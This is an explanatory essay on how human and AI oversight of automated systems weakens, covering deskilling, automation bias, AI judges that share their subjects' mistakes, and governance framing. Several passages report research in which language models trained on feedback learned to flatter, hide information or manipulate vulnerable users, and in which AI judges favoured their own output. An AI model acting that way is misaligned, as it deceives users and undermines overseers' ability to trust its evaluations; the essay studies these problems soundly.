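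Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have that time.

The loss of manual skill can take a generation to show. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reports a concern that these plants were relying on skills later operators would never acquire. The most reliable plants might need to spend the most on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce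 a fault nobody has foreseen, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Its central claim is that a more capable system can weaken human oversight, since people hand it more of the work that kept them competent. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) makes a related criticism of regulation, which assumes that people can oversee AI but offers no way to develop that ability.

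When a system improves but its reviewer loses skill, either more or fewer errors may get through. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in every 1,000 decisions and a practised reviewer catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. An improved system makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer, now out of practice, catches 8, so 12 get through. If the reviewer had still caught 12 of the 20, only 8 would have got through, fewer than at the start. Whether delegation does harm overall depends on how quickly skill fades compared with how quickly the system improves, and few studies have measured how quickly skill fades.

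### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

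This was an observational study comparing one period with the next, so something else that changed in those months, such as the season or the mix of patients, may have caused the fall instead of the AI. The review's search for direct evidence that doctors lose skill through AI found only this study.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

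| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

The two studies tested slightly different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish result may have more to do with attention than with lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking it.

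The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

### Deference to automated advice

A skilled overseer still has to pay attention. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

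When a computer decides faster than its operator and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding what is acceptable. Bainbridge called the operator's job an "impossible task".

Lapses of attention can also lead to further lapses. Suppose a system makes 10 errors a week and an alert reviewer catches 9. If the reviewer grows less careful and catches only 4, the number of logged errors falls by more than half, even though the system hasn't changed. The system seems to have improved, which gives the reviewer a new reason to relax.

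Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated advice too readily *automation bias*. It was a known problem among pilots long before modern AI. In flight-simulator studies cited in the World Economic Forum article, professional pilots made errors in around 55% of cases even though the information needed to catch the fault was in front of them.

Newer experiments have measured the effect with medical AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists were told that an AI system had suggested a category for each breast scan, though some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These figures compare good advice with bad advice rather than with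 no advice, so part of each gap reflects help from the good advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Advice from a standard model raised it by 2.9 points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model hardly helped, since accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI.

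Training people about AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half then received advice from a language model with errors planted in three of six cases, and they scored about 14 points lower on diagnosis than the doctors who received correct advice. The EU's AI Act asks that overseers remain aware of automation bias, so it relies a good deal on awareness to counter that bias.

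Deference is often reasonable, however. A doctor who is right 73% of the time should usually accept advice that is right 90% of the time, and can improve on it only by recognizing when it is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed about 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and reduce it when the AI was better. Adding a human reviewer to a system that outperforms people can therefore lower its accuracy, even though that reviewer may be the only safeguard against a rare and serious failure.

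Many laws nevertheless depend on such reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require meaningful human input. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

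Green's other criticism is that a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so under these policies an agency may adopt one that it would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who approved the decision instead of on those who chose or built the algorithm. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before relying on them to do so.

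### Preferences that a system can move

In the cases so far, the overseers knew what they wanted, even if they had become worse at getting it. Developers usually train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, as shown by their clicks, ratings or choices between answers. The people who supply these signals judge the system, and if using it changes their preferences, the goal r in the feedback loop depends on the state x.

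Suppose a video service can show a user named Bob either ordinary news on two evenings or conspiracy videos on both. On the first evening, Bob would rate a conspiracy video at −1 and news at 0. Watching the conspiracy video would change his preferences, so on the second evening he would rate another one at +3 and news still at 0. Watching news first would leave his preferences unchanged.

| Whose preferences count | News twice | Conspiracy videos twice |
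|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Bob's at each moment | 0 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The instruction "satisfy Bob's preferences" fits all three rows, but it means recommending news in the first and conspiracy videos in the other two. Even complete information about Bob, including exactly how each video would change him, would not determine what the instruction requires.

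In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that the mathematical structure of a case may not determine which preferences should count. In an example similar to theirs, the service offers exercise classes instead, which Bob dislikes on the first evening and loves on the second. With the same numbers as before, most people would want the service to offer the classes, even though Bob's original preferences were against them. Somebody has to make a moral judgement about which influences are legitimate.

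Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of planning so that the person's way of evaluating outcomes can change. In their model, θ is the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and R_θ is the ratings that a person in that state would give. The system's action affects both the outside world and the next θ. They call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every R_θ that the person could come to have.

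Existing methods implicitly use one or another of these ratings. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time count the user's preferences at each moment. Training a chatbot on people's verdicts about finished answers comes closer to counting preferences at the end, so it can reward flattery or hiding information when these improve the verdict. Carroll and colleagues studied cases with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second. They proved that a system that maximizes satisfaction at each moment and plans far enough ahead will move the person to the second set if the person's long-run average satisfaction can be higher there than it could ever be without the change.

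Shortening the period a system plans for removes some of these incentives, because the system cannot learn a form of manipulation that takes longer than that period. But a system that looks only one step ahead may favour clickbait, which attracts attention but later reduces trust.

Counting only a person's initial preferences also has problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the service learns his tastes, it will keep him believing and restore his belief if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original wish would make him a poet and keep him one, even if he became miserable.

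Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of success and found fault with all of them. One of their own allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no AI, under every set of preferences they could come to hold. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But when the possible preferences conflict strongly, the only policy left may be to do nothing, which would also rule out the exercise classes. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without any theory to help friends whose wishes change.

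These results show which incentives a training method creates, not how real systems respond to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide some experimental evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. The experiment shows how a system can exploit weaknesses in its judges, but not how far chatbots have changed the lasting preferences of real people.

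### AI judges that share the mistakes they look for

People increasingly use AI systems to check another AI system's work when they are too slow or too unskilled to do it themselves. This avoids lapses caused by boredom, but developers build AI judges with much the same methods as the models being judged, so a change in the technology being overseen also changes the tools used to oversee it.

Epoch AI, a research organization that follows AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models have to meet the standards expected of human work. In the November round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Models also preferred their own output to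 better human work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. If they had relied on the models' preferences, they might have replaced good work with worse and recorded an improvement.

Earlier studies had found that language models favour their own writing and judgements. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) considers two innocent explanations for this. A model's own answers may really be better, though some of the bias remains when researchers account for quality. Models may also prefer familiar text, and their own text is the most familiar to them.

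Knowing who wrote something seems to matter less. In an experiment in *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI graded code after being told who had written it. Neither gave meaningfully higher grades to code credited to its own company, and both rated code slightly higher when told a human had written it. If a judge's preference comes from the text itself, removing the author's name would do little to make the judge fair.

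A more obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough. Nine models judged other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

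The favouritism extended beyond model families. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because similar models are often accurate too. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Their measure of similarity is based on the mistakes two models share. Suppose that a model and its judge would each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and that the judge approves any wrong answer it would have given itself. If their mistakes are unrelated, they coincide on about 10 questions, so the judge approves about 10 wrong answers. If half of their mistakes coincide, the judge approves 50, even though its own accuracy hasn't changed.

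The standard formula corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would show by chance:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With 50 shared mistakes, both models are wrong on 50 questions and both are right on 850, so c_obs is 0.90 and k is about 0.44. With 10 shared mistakes, k is zero. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence in each option as well as their final choice.

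They then applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. An overseer who replaces an old judge with a better one therefore gets fewer mistakes overall, but the judged model may also make a larger share of those that remain. A panel of judges offers less protection than it seems to if the judges are all wrong about the same questions.

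Differences between models can be useful as well. Goel and colleagues repeated experiments in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one, using 12 pairs of small models on 15 tasks. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less like the teacher's. Part of the gain came from things the teacher knew and the student did not, so a weaker overseer can still help if it knows things the stronger model does not.

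These findings are all correlations. To show that similarity causes the favouritism, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. The models were also older than those now in use, and the measure of similarity relied on multiple-choice questions. Real oversight often involves long tasks, where checking an answer may be easier than producing one. For example, a judge can run a program and see it fail without knowing how to write it.

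### Institutions that no longer need people

Most of the earlier examples involve an overseer with a definite task. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to whole societies, where the overseers are citizens, workers and customers. They keep the state and the economy more or less on course by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.

On this view, these controls work partly because institutions depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public has some reason to keep it educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, that reason weakens.

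Competition makes it hard to stop delegating work to AI. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them, and a government that refuses to use AI may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to delegate can be sensible on its own. People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and AI-made news and entertainment can shape what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence in this way without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner.

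The evidence is strongest for the early steps and thin for the later ones. AI can already do many tasks that people are paid for, though Epoch's tests show that it still only partly substitutes for people, even in research and office work. Countries that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes offer a partial test of the claim that governments respond less to people they do not need. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

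The Norwegian case supports a strong reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that rights can outlast the dependence that helped create them. Pensioners provide little labour, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. People who own shares or receive a public income could likewise keep their power as customers after losing their jobs. This reply assumes that elections, courts and property rights keep working. Pensioners today live among people whose work the state still needs, and no country has tested how well those protections hold when almost nobody's work is needed.

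Another reply is that AI could strengthen people's oversight. Faithful assistants could read every bill before parliament, warn users when they were losing influence and help millions of people organize. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because good advice does not replace the bargaining power of someone whose work is needed. Workers whom nobody needs can strike with excellent advice and still achieve nothing. Voters are in a better position, as long as their votes still decide who governs.

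The process is also slow enough to give people time to respond. Governments already sacrifice efficiency for other goals, for example by keeping juries and limiting working hours, so competition does not determine everything they do. Such rules are easier to pass while the people who want them still have something to withhold.

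## Who sets the boundary and the goal of the system

In the example of Bob's video service, the instruction to satisfy his preferences had no definite meaning until somebody decided which ones counted. Larger systems need similar decisions before anyone can oversee them. Such a decision, called a *framing*, sets where a system ends, what counts as a problem in it and what would count as success. Framing is easy for a household with a thermostat, because the room ends at its walls and the people who live there choose the temperature. A government planning its electricity supply, however, has to decide whether the system is only power stations and cables or also the houses that use the power. It also has to weigh cheap electricity against low emissions and fewer power cuts.

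Control theory takes the goal r and the list of things that make up the state x as given from outside. An embedded overseer and the firms and citizens it oversees often help to choose both, and they may not agree.

### Apart from the universe or part of it

*Second-order cybernetics* is the branch of cybernetics that includes the observer in what it studies. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, a talk to family therapists, the physicist Heinz von Foerster (1991) called ordinary cybernetics the study of observed systems and second-order cybernetics the study of observing systems. Family therapists can hardly avoid second-order cybernetics, since their questions change how the family behaves in the room.

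Von Foerster rejected the principle of scientific objectivity, which he took to mean that the observer's properties must stay out of the description. He pointed out that observing and describing are themselves properties of the observer, so without them there would be no description. Likewise, a scientist needs a brain to write a theory of the brain, and a complete theory would have to explain how the scientist came to write it. But most scientists use "objectivity" to mean only that different observers should get the same reading from the same thermometer, which doesn't require pretending that the observers are absent.

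He then asked whether a person is "apart from" the universe or "part of" it. A person apart from it watches events as if through a peephole, while a person who is part of it changes both themselves and the universe whenever they act. Von Foerster held that no fact or rule of logic settles this question, unlike the question of whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, where anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has to accept the answer. People therefore choose their answer, and he concluded that they are responsible for that choice. He thought institutions help people avoid this responsibility. In a hierarchy everyone can say that the order came from somebody else, and an official who appeals to objectivity can present a choice as something the facts required.

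That complaint fits much official language, but the argument behind it is weaker. An overseer's version of the question is narrower and usually has a factual answer. Economists can investigate whether firms set prices by what they expect the central bank to do, and any such effect would remain even if the bank thought of itself as apart from the economy. Responsibility doesn't depend on a free choice between answers, either. An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge is responsible for the mistake, although the calculation had only one right answer. The argument does support the smaller point that evidence can show an overseer what effects it has, but not which of them it ought to care about.

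### The yacht and the buoy

In *A Ship without a Rudder*, Glanville argues that people judge a system's stability against a goal. They call a yacht's course stable because the yacht keeps heading for a buoy, and a room's temperature stable because it stays near the set temperature. The goal must itself be stable to serve as a reference, so by the same reasoning it needs a goal of its own. This chain either goes on forever or closes in a circle, in which the goal is its own reference or the goal and the system serve as references for each other.

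Glanville concluded that something becomes a goal only when an observer treats it as one. Someone watching a yacht head for a buoy picks out the yacht as the system and the buoy as its goal, and credits the yacht with the purpose of getting there. Observer, yacht and buoy then form a larger system. To an onlooker who sees no goal, the yacht's movements may look as random as those of a ship without a rudder, and an onlooker who still calls the yacht stable has to assume a hidden goal inside it. Whether the helmsman counts as part of the yacht also depends on the observer. People on shore include the helmsman, while the helmsman treats the yacht as a separate thing to steer.

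The endless regress of goals is less troubling than it sounds. A chain holds the buoy to the seabed, and the buoy has to stay put only until the yacht arrives. The buoy needs a goal of its own only under Glanville's definition of stability, as he more or less acknowledges.

Observers choose which questions to ask about a system, but its behaviour can still prove their descriptions wrong. Suppose two people on shore watch a yacht approach a buoy. One says it is racing and will turn there, and the other says it is making for the harbour beyond. Both descriptions fit what they have seen so far, but if the yacht sails straight past the buoy, the first was wrong, whoever was watching. Boundaries can fail in the same way, as the physiologist's did when the insulin-producing cells changed over ten years. But observation can't settle what the yacht should do if the owner wants to win the race and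 the crew want to be home before dark.

The main difficulty for someone designing an oversight system is that "observer" covers too many jobs. Glanville uses the word for whoever defines the system, whoever gives it a goal and the helmsman who steers towards that goal. He also writes that "observation is steering, steering is observing". In a national electricity system, these jobs usually belong to different bodies. Parliament sets the targets, a regulator writes the market rules, a control room balances the grid and statisticians count the power cuts. A designer needs to know which of them can overrule which, and what happens when they disagree.

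Glanville lists four positions an observer can take. He leaves only a question mark for the observer who is inside the system and looks inwards because, he argues, outsiders cannot speak about it. A central bank estimating its own credibility is in that position. Von Foerster offers a practical rule, to act so as to increase the number of choices, but the rule gives no way to compare one person's choices with another's. For example, a new motorway gives drivers more choices but may leave the people living beside it with fewer.

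### Appraisal and commitment

In *Moving Inside or Outside?* (2006), a working paper that became a journal article the next year, Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling pointed out an inconsistency in research on sustainable technology. Researchers described government as one part of a socio-technical system, connected to firms, users and machines. But when they recommended policies, they tended to write as if government stood outside the system and could adjust it from there.

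Smith and Stirling divide governing into two activities. *Appraisal* is everything people do to understand a system, such as studies, forecasts, consultations and arguments about what the results mean. *Commitment* is what ties people to a particular way of running it, including investments, subsidies, contracts, fuel pipelines, customers' demand and public declarations. A minister's speech can do both. It contributes to appraisal if it lists the strengths and weaknesses of nuclear power, and it makes a commitment if it declares that the country must have nuclear power, because investors and officials may start to plan around that declaration.

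Organizations' commitments also affect their appraisals. To change an energy system, a government needs the money and skills of organizations including utility companies, regulators and builders of gas-fired power stations. Most of them benefit from the present system, and their experience of it affects what they consider realistic.

An appraisal can be broad or narrow, depending on how many issues, options, uncertainties and points of view it covers. Whether broad or narrow, it can "close down" the decision that follows by ending in a single recommendation, or "open up" the decision by showing which option does best under which assumptions. For example, a huge public consultation may still produce one official answer, and a small technical study can open up a decision by reporting how its results change with its assumptions.

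Smith and Stirling build two deliberately extreme types from these pieces. In *governance on the outside*, there is one system to know, appraisal identifies the best plan for it, and people then align their commitments with that plan. In *governance on the inside*, several framings of the system persist throughout. Appraisal informs the decision but doesn't determine it, and politics settles the argument only temporarily.

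### One electricity decision, made twice

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt coal-fired power station will close in ten years. The energy ministry is considering gas, nuclear power, or a combination of wind, solar and storage. Its experts score each option out of ten, with high scores for low cost, low emissions and high reliability.

| Option | Cost | Emissions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 9 | 2 | 7 |
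| Nuclear | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Wind, solar and storage | 6 | 8 | 4 |

On the outside approach, the decision goes as follows.

1. The ministry defines the problem as a shortage of 1,000 megawatts.
2. It consults the utility company, climate campaigners and householders, and treats what each group says as one piece of a jigsaw.
3. The experts combine the pieces and average the marks. Nuclear power comes first with 6.7, and the other two options get 6.0 each.
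4. The government signs a contract for a nuclear station and persuades or compels the others to go along with it. It then checks whether the builders are on time and within budget.

If the project goes badly, the ministry can conclude either that the experts got something wrong or that too few people cooperated. It has no reason to reconsider whether the problem really was a shortage of 1,000 megawatts.

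The inside approach starts from the same closure, but the ministry asks each group what it thinks the system and the problem are. The utility sees the system as power stations and paying customers, and counts only cost and reliability. The campaigners include the climate and count emissions double. The householders include their houses, because they want to be warm at a price they can afford. Insulation could reduce demand by 300 megawatts, an option the experts missed because they had treated demand as fixed. With less power to supply, gas would get marks of 9, 4 and 8, and wind, solar and storage would get 8, 8 and 6. The nuclear station comes in only one size, so its marks wouldn't change.

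| Framing | Gas | Nuclear | Wind, solar and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Utility | 8.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Campaigners | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Householders | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

The ministry publishes the whole table instead of only its own row. Parliament debates it and, after some bargaining, votes for 300 megawatts' worth of insulation, 400 megawatts of wind, solar and storage, and a 300-megawatt gas plant, with a review in five years. Nuclear power loses, but everyone can see which assumptions would have favoured it, and its supporters can reopen the debate if those assumptions turn out to be right.

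Parliament's plan isn't necessarily better than the nuclear station. It may cost more, and Smith and Stirling accept that keeping several options going can look wasteful in the short term. But the country can drop or expand one part of the plan without abandoning the rest, which is much harder with a half-built nuclear station.

The ministry could try to avoid the bargaining by letting the three groups vote on two options at a time. Gas beats nuclear power, with the votes of the utility and the householders. Nuclear power beats wind, solar and storage, with the votes of the utility and the campaigners. Wind, solar and storage beat gas, with the votes of the campaigners and the householders. Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

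Smith and Stirling cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They infer that there can be no definitive way to combine divergent interests into one ordering. This goes a little too far, because Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, and a method that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid this result. For example, averaging the three groups' marks would put gas first with 6.7. But to use the average, somebody has to decide that a mark from the utility is worth the same as a mark from a householder.

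### Difficulties on both sides

In Smith and Stirling's view, better data and stronger powers would not make the outside approach work, because the groups' pictures are not partial views of the same system. The utility's electricity system and the householders' are different objects, and combining them doesn't produce a third that both would recognize. The groups also change as they negotiate. Once they agree on a plan, each group's original picture fits the new situation less well than it did the old one, and everyone has to learn again.

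Smith and Stirling acknowledge that the inside approach has its own difficulties. One of these is relativism, since if every framing is legitimate, a group could choose one that denies an awkward fact. They answer that physical equipment and established institutions limit which framings can work. A wind turbine produces no power on a still day, however a group frames the situation, and a plan that ignores this will fail in a way that all the groups can see.

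People also need a shared picture of the system to coordinate their work. Control room operators must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, which they cannot do if the engineers disagree about which power lines belong to the grid. Smith and Stirling concede that treating the system as an object makes coordinated action easier, if those involved agree on what the object is. They expect real governments to alternate between the two types, settling on a picture of the system in order to act and reconsidering it when it stops working. Smith and Stirling themselves prefer the inside view and regard the separation of governors from governed as a convenient fiction.

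Equal partnership is another weak point, because the utility can pay for its own studies and most householders cannot. Events elsewhere can also upset any settlement. A ministry of industry may be subsidizing cheap power for factories, or a war may make security of supply the main election issue.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the outside approach. Smith and Stirling say that hardly anyone in the literature holds it in its pure form. A competent planning department would have tested other weights before recommending the nuclear station, and might well have thought of insulation. Such a department would differ from the inside type mainly in who makes the final choice. Voters know who is responsible when politicians choose, whereas analysts present their choice as a finding.

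### Opening up a debate and still being able to act

Reflexive governance covers ways of governing that take account of the new problems governing itself creates. Voß, Kemp and Bauknecht (2006), in *Reflexive governance*, the concluding chapter of a book on the subject, identified a central conflict in it. A government that considers few causes, goals and people will probably overlook something that later causes trouble, but one that considers all of them may never decide. They called this the "efficacy paradox" and didn't think anyone could resolve it.

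Unanimous agreement quickly becomes less likely as more groups join a negotiation. If each group has a 90% chance of accepting a given plan, independently of the others, five groups will all accept it 59% of the time, but 20 groups only 12% of the time. Real groups influence each other, which may make agreement more or less likely. A majority vote avoids the need for unanimity but overrules the groups that disagree.

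Voß and colleagues describe two ways of combining openness with decision-making. A government can open the debate for a while, then settle on one plan, try it and revise it. Or it can run several plans as experiments and compare the results, much as adaptive management does. In the electricity example, three towns could each try a different mix of insulation, solar power and storage. This works for things that towns can do separately, but a nuclear station is hard to test on a small scale before a country commits to it.

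A government can also limit the disruption by reopening one part of the problem at a time. It might first extend its energy forecasts to include how companies and voters will react, then reconsider its goals, and only then look for new policies. But the parts are connected, so a change in one tends to reopen the others. Voß and colleagues admit that finding the right balance depends more on judgment than on scientific method.

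They are more optimistic about people who argue in bad faith. A company that joins a public debate only to protect its profits still has to answer its opponents' strongest points, so its plans come to reflect facts it would have preferred to ignore. This is plausible when the company needs public approval, but less so when it can get what it wants in private.

Judging whether reflexive governance works is harder still. Voß and colleagues would judge the process by whether diverse views get an equal hearing, rather than measure results against targets set in advance, because learning may show that the targets were wrong. They also call for indicators of changes in institutions and in how people define problems. But without some fixed measure of results, a government could hold good discussions for ten years, build nothing, and still claim success because the participants had learned from them.

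### The dispute over managed transitions

The Dutch government applied some of these ideas when it set out to change the country's energy, transport and farming systems through *transition management*, which combines a long-term vision with many small experiments. In *CAUTION! Transitions ahead* (2007), Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker of Lancaster University asked who manages such a transition, and on whose behalf.

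To manage a transition, somebody first has to define the system to be managed. Shove and Walker regard that step as political, although advocates of transition management often present it as technical. The managers are part of the system, which limits how much of it they can see, but the definition tends to place them outside it, as if they could control it from there. Inviting the public to take part doesn't necessarily help, since people's visions of the future come from the systems they live in now, and a consultation can absorb dissent without acting on it.

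The boundary also determines which changes the managers notice. Shove and Walker observed that transition managers concentrated on technology and supply, and paid little attention to the spread of air conditioning or daily showering. Suppose a programme reduces the emissions from each unit of electricity by 20%, while air conditioning and other new habits raise consumption by 30%. Total emissions then rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), but managers who draw the boundary around the power stations will record the 20% reduction as a success.

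Rotmans and Kemp (2008), in *Detour Ahead*, replied that "managing" here means adjusting, adapting and influencing, not commanding. Transition managers try many small experiments, expand the ones that succeed, abandon the others and revise the vision as they learn. This is a good answer to the charge that they imagine themselves at a control panel, but it leaves open who has the authority to decide which experiments have succeeded, and by what standard.

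The Dutch experience gives the critics some support. Kemp, Rotmans and Loorbach found in *Assessing the Dutch Energy Transition Policy* that established companies and organizations had played too large a part in the energy programme. They still judged the method useful because it gave step-by-step policy a long-term direction. Two of the three had also written the reply, so their criticism of the programme is stronger evidence than their approval of the method.

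Walker and Shove (2007) made the related criticism that reflexive governance in general brings some disagreements into the open but frames the debate in a way that obscures others. In the electricity example, the inside approach let three groups challenge the ministry's framing, but the ministry had chosen those groups and had not included people living next to the site of the new gas plant.

Shove and Walker borrowed from the innovation scholar Arie Rip the idea that an "illusion of agency" can be productive, because people who believe they can steer will at least act and repair things. They did not conclude that governments should give up, but they went further than their evidence when they called the system "unsteerable". A government that bans coal-fired power stations can be fairly sure that their number will fall, even if it cannot foresee what else will change.

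### Where two AI frameworks draw the line

Two recent frameworks for overseeing AI deal with the boundary in different ways. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, treats the governance of AI as a control problem. The "stack" has six layers, which run from turning values into measurable limits, through safeguards and continuous auditing, up to a governance board. Basir insists that responsibility has to be part of the system's own dynamics and not a policy laid on top. The mathematics is the standard feedback loop, with κ for the limits and procedures that the governance board has approved:

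$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(y_{0:t};\, \kappa).$$

The state x is much broader than in most engineering. Besides the AI model and its data, it includes how much people rely on the model, how often they overrule it and how much pressure they work under. The interventions u include tightening a limit and returning to an earlier version of the model. The policy chooses among them using all the measurements so far.

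The system therefore includes organizational behaviour but not the rules for governing it. The function f depends on u but not on π or κ, so people in the model respond to interventions but not to the rules behind them. Lucas criticized the same omission in economic models.

One of Basir's measures, the share of decisions that a person has meaningfully reviewed, shows why it matters. In Basir's example, a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and this share must be at least 80%. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 cases and staff review 700 of them, or 70%. If the staff know the limit, they can react to κ, which f leaves out, by clicking "reviewed" on another 100 cases without looking at them. A log that counts clicks will then show 80%, and no intervention will follow.

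This depends on where the board sets the limit, whereas engineers normally expect a disturbance to be the same whatever the policy. Basir could still classify it as a disturbance, since the paper's list of disturbances includes users' adaptation. Basir also foresees deliberate gaming and suggests random inspections to counter it. Another equation in the paper counts "operational policies" as part of the system's state, so the system's boundary is not consistent throughout. Adding κ to f would repair the model formally, but the hospital would then need to know how its staff respond to limits it has never tried. Basir describes the equations as illustrative and claims no guarantee of stability.

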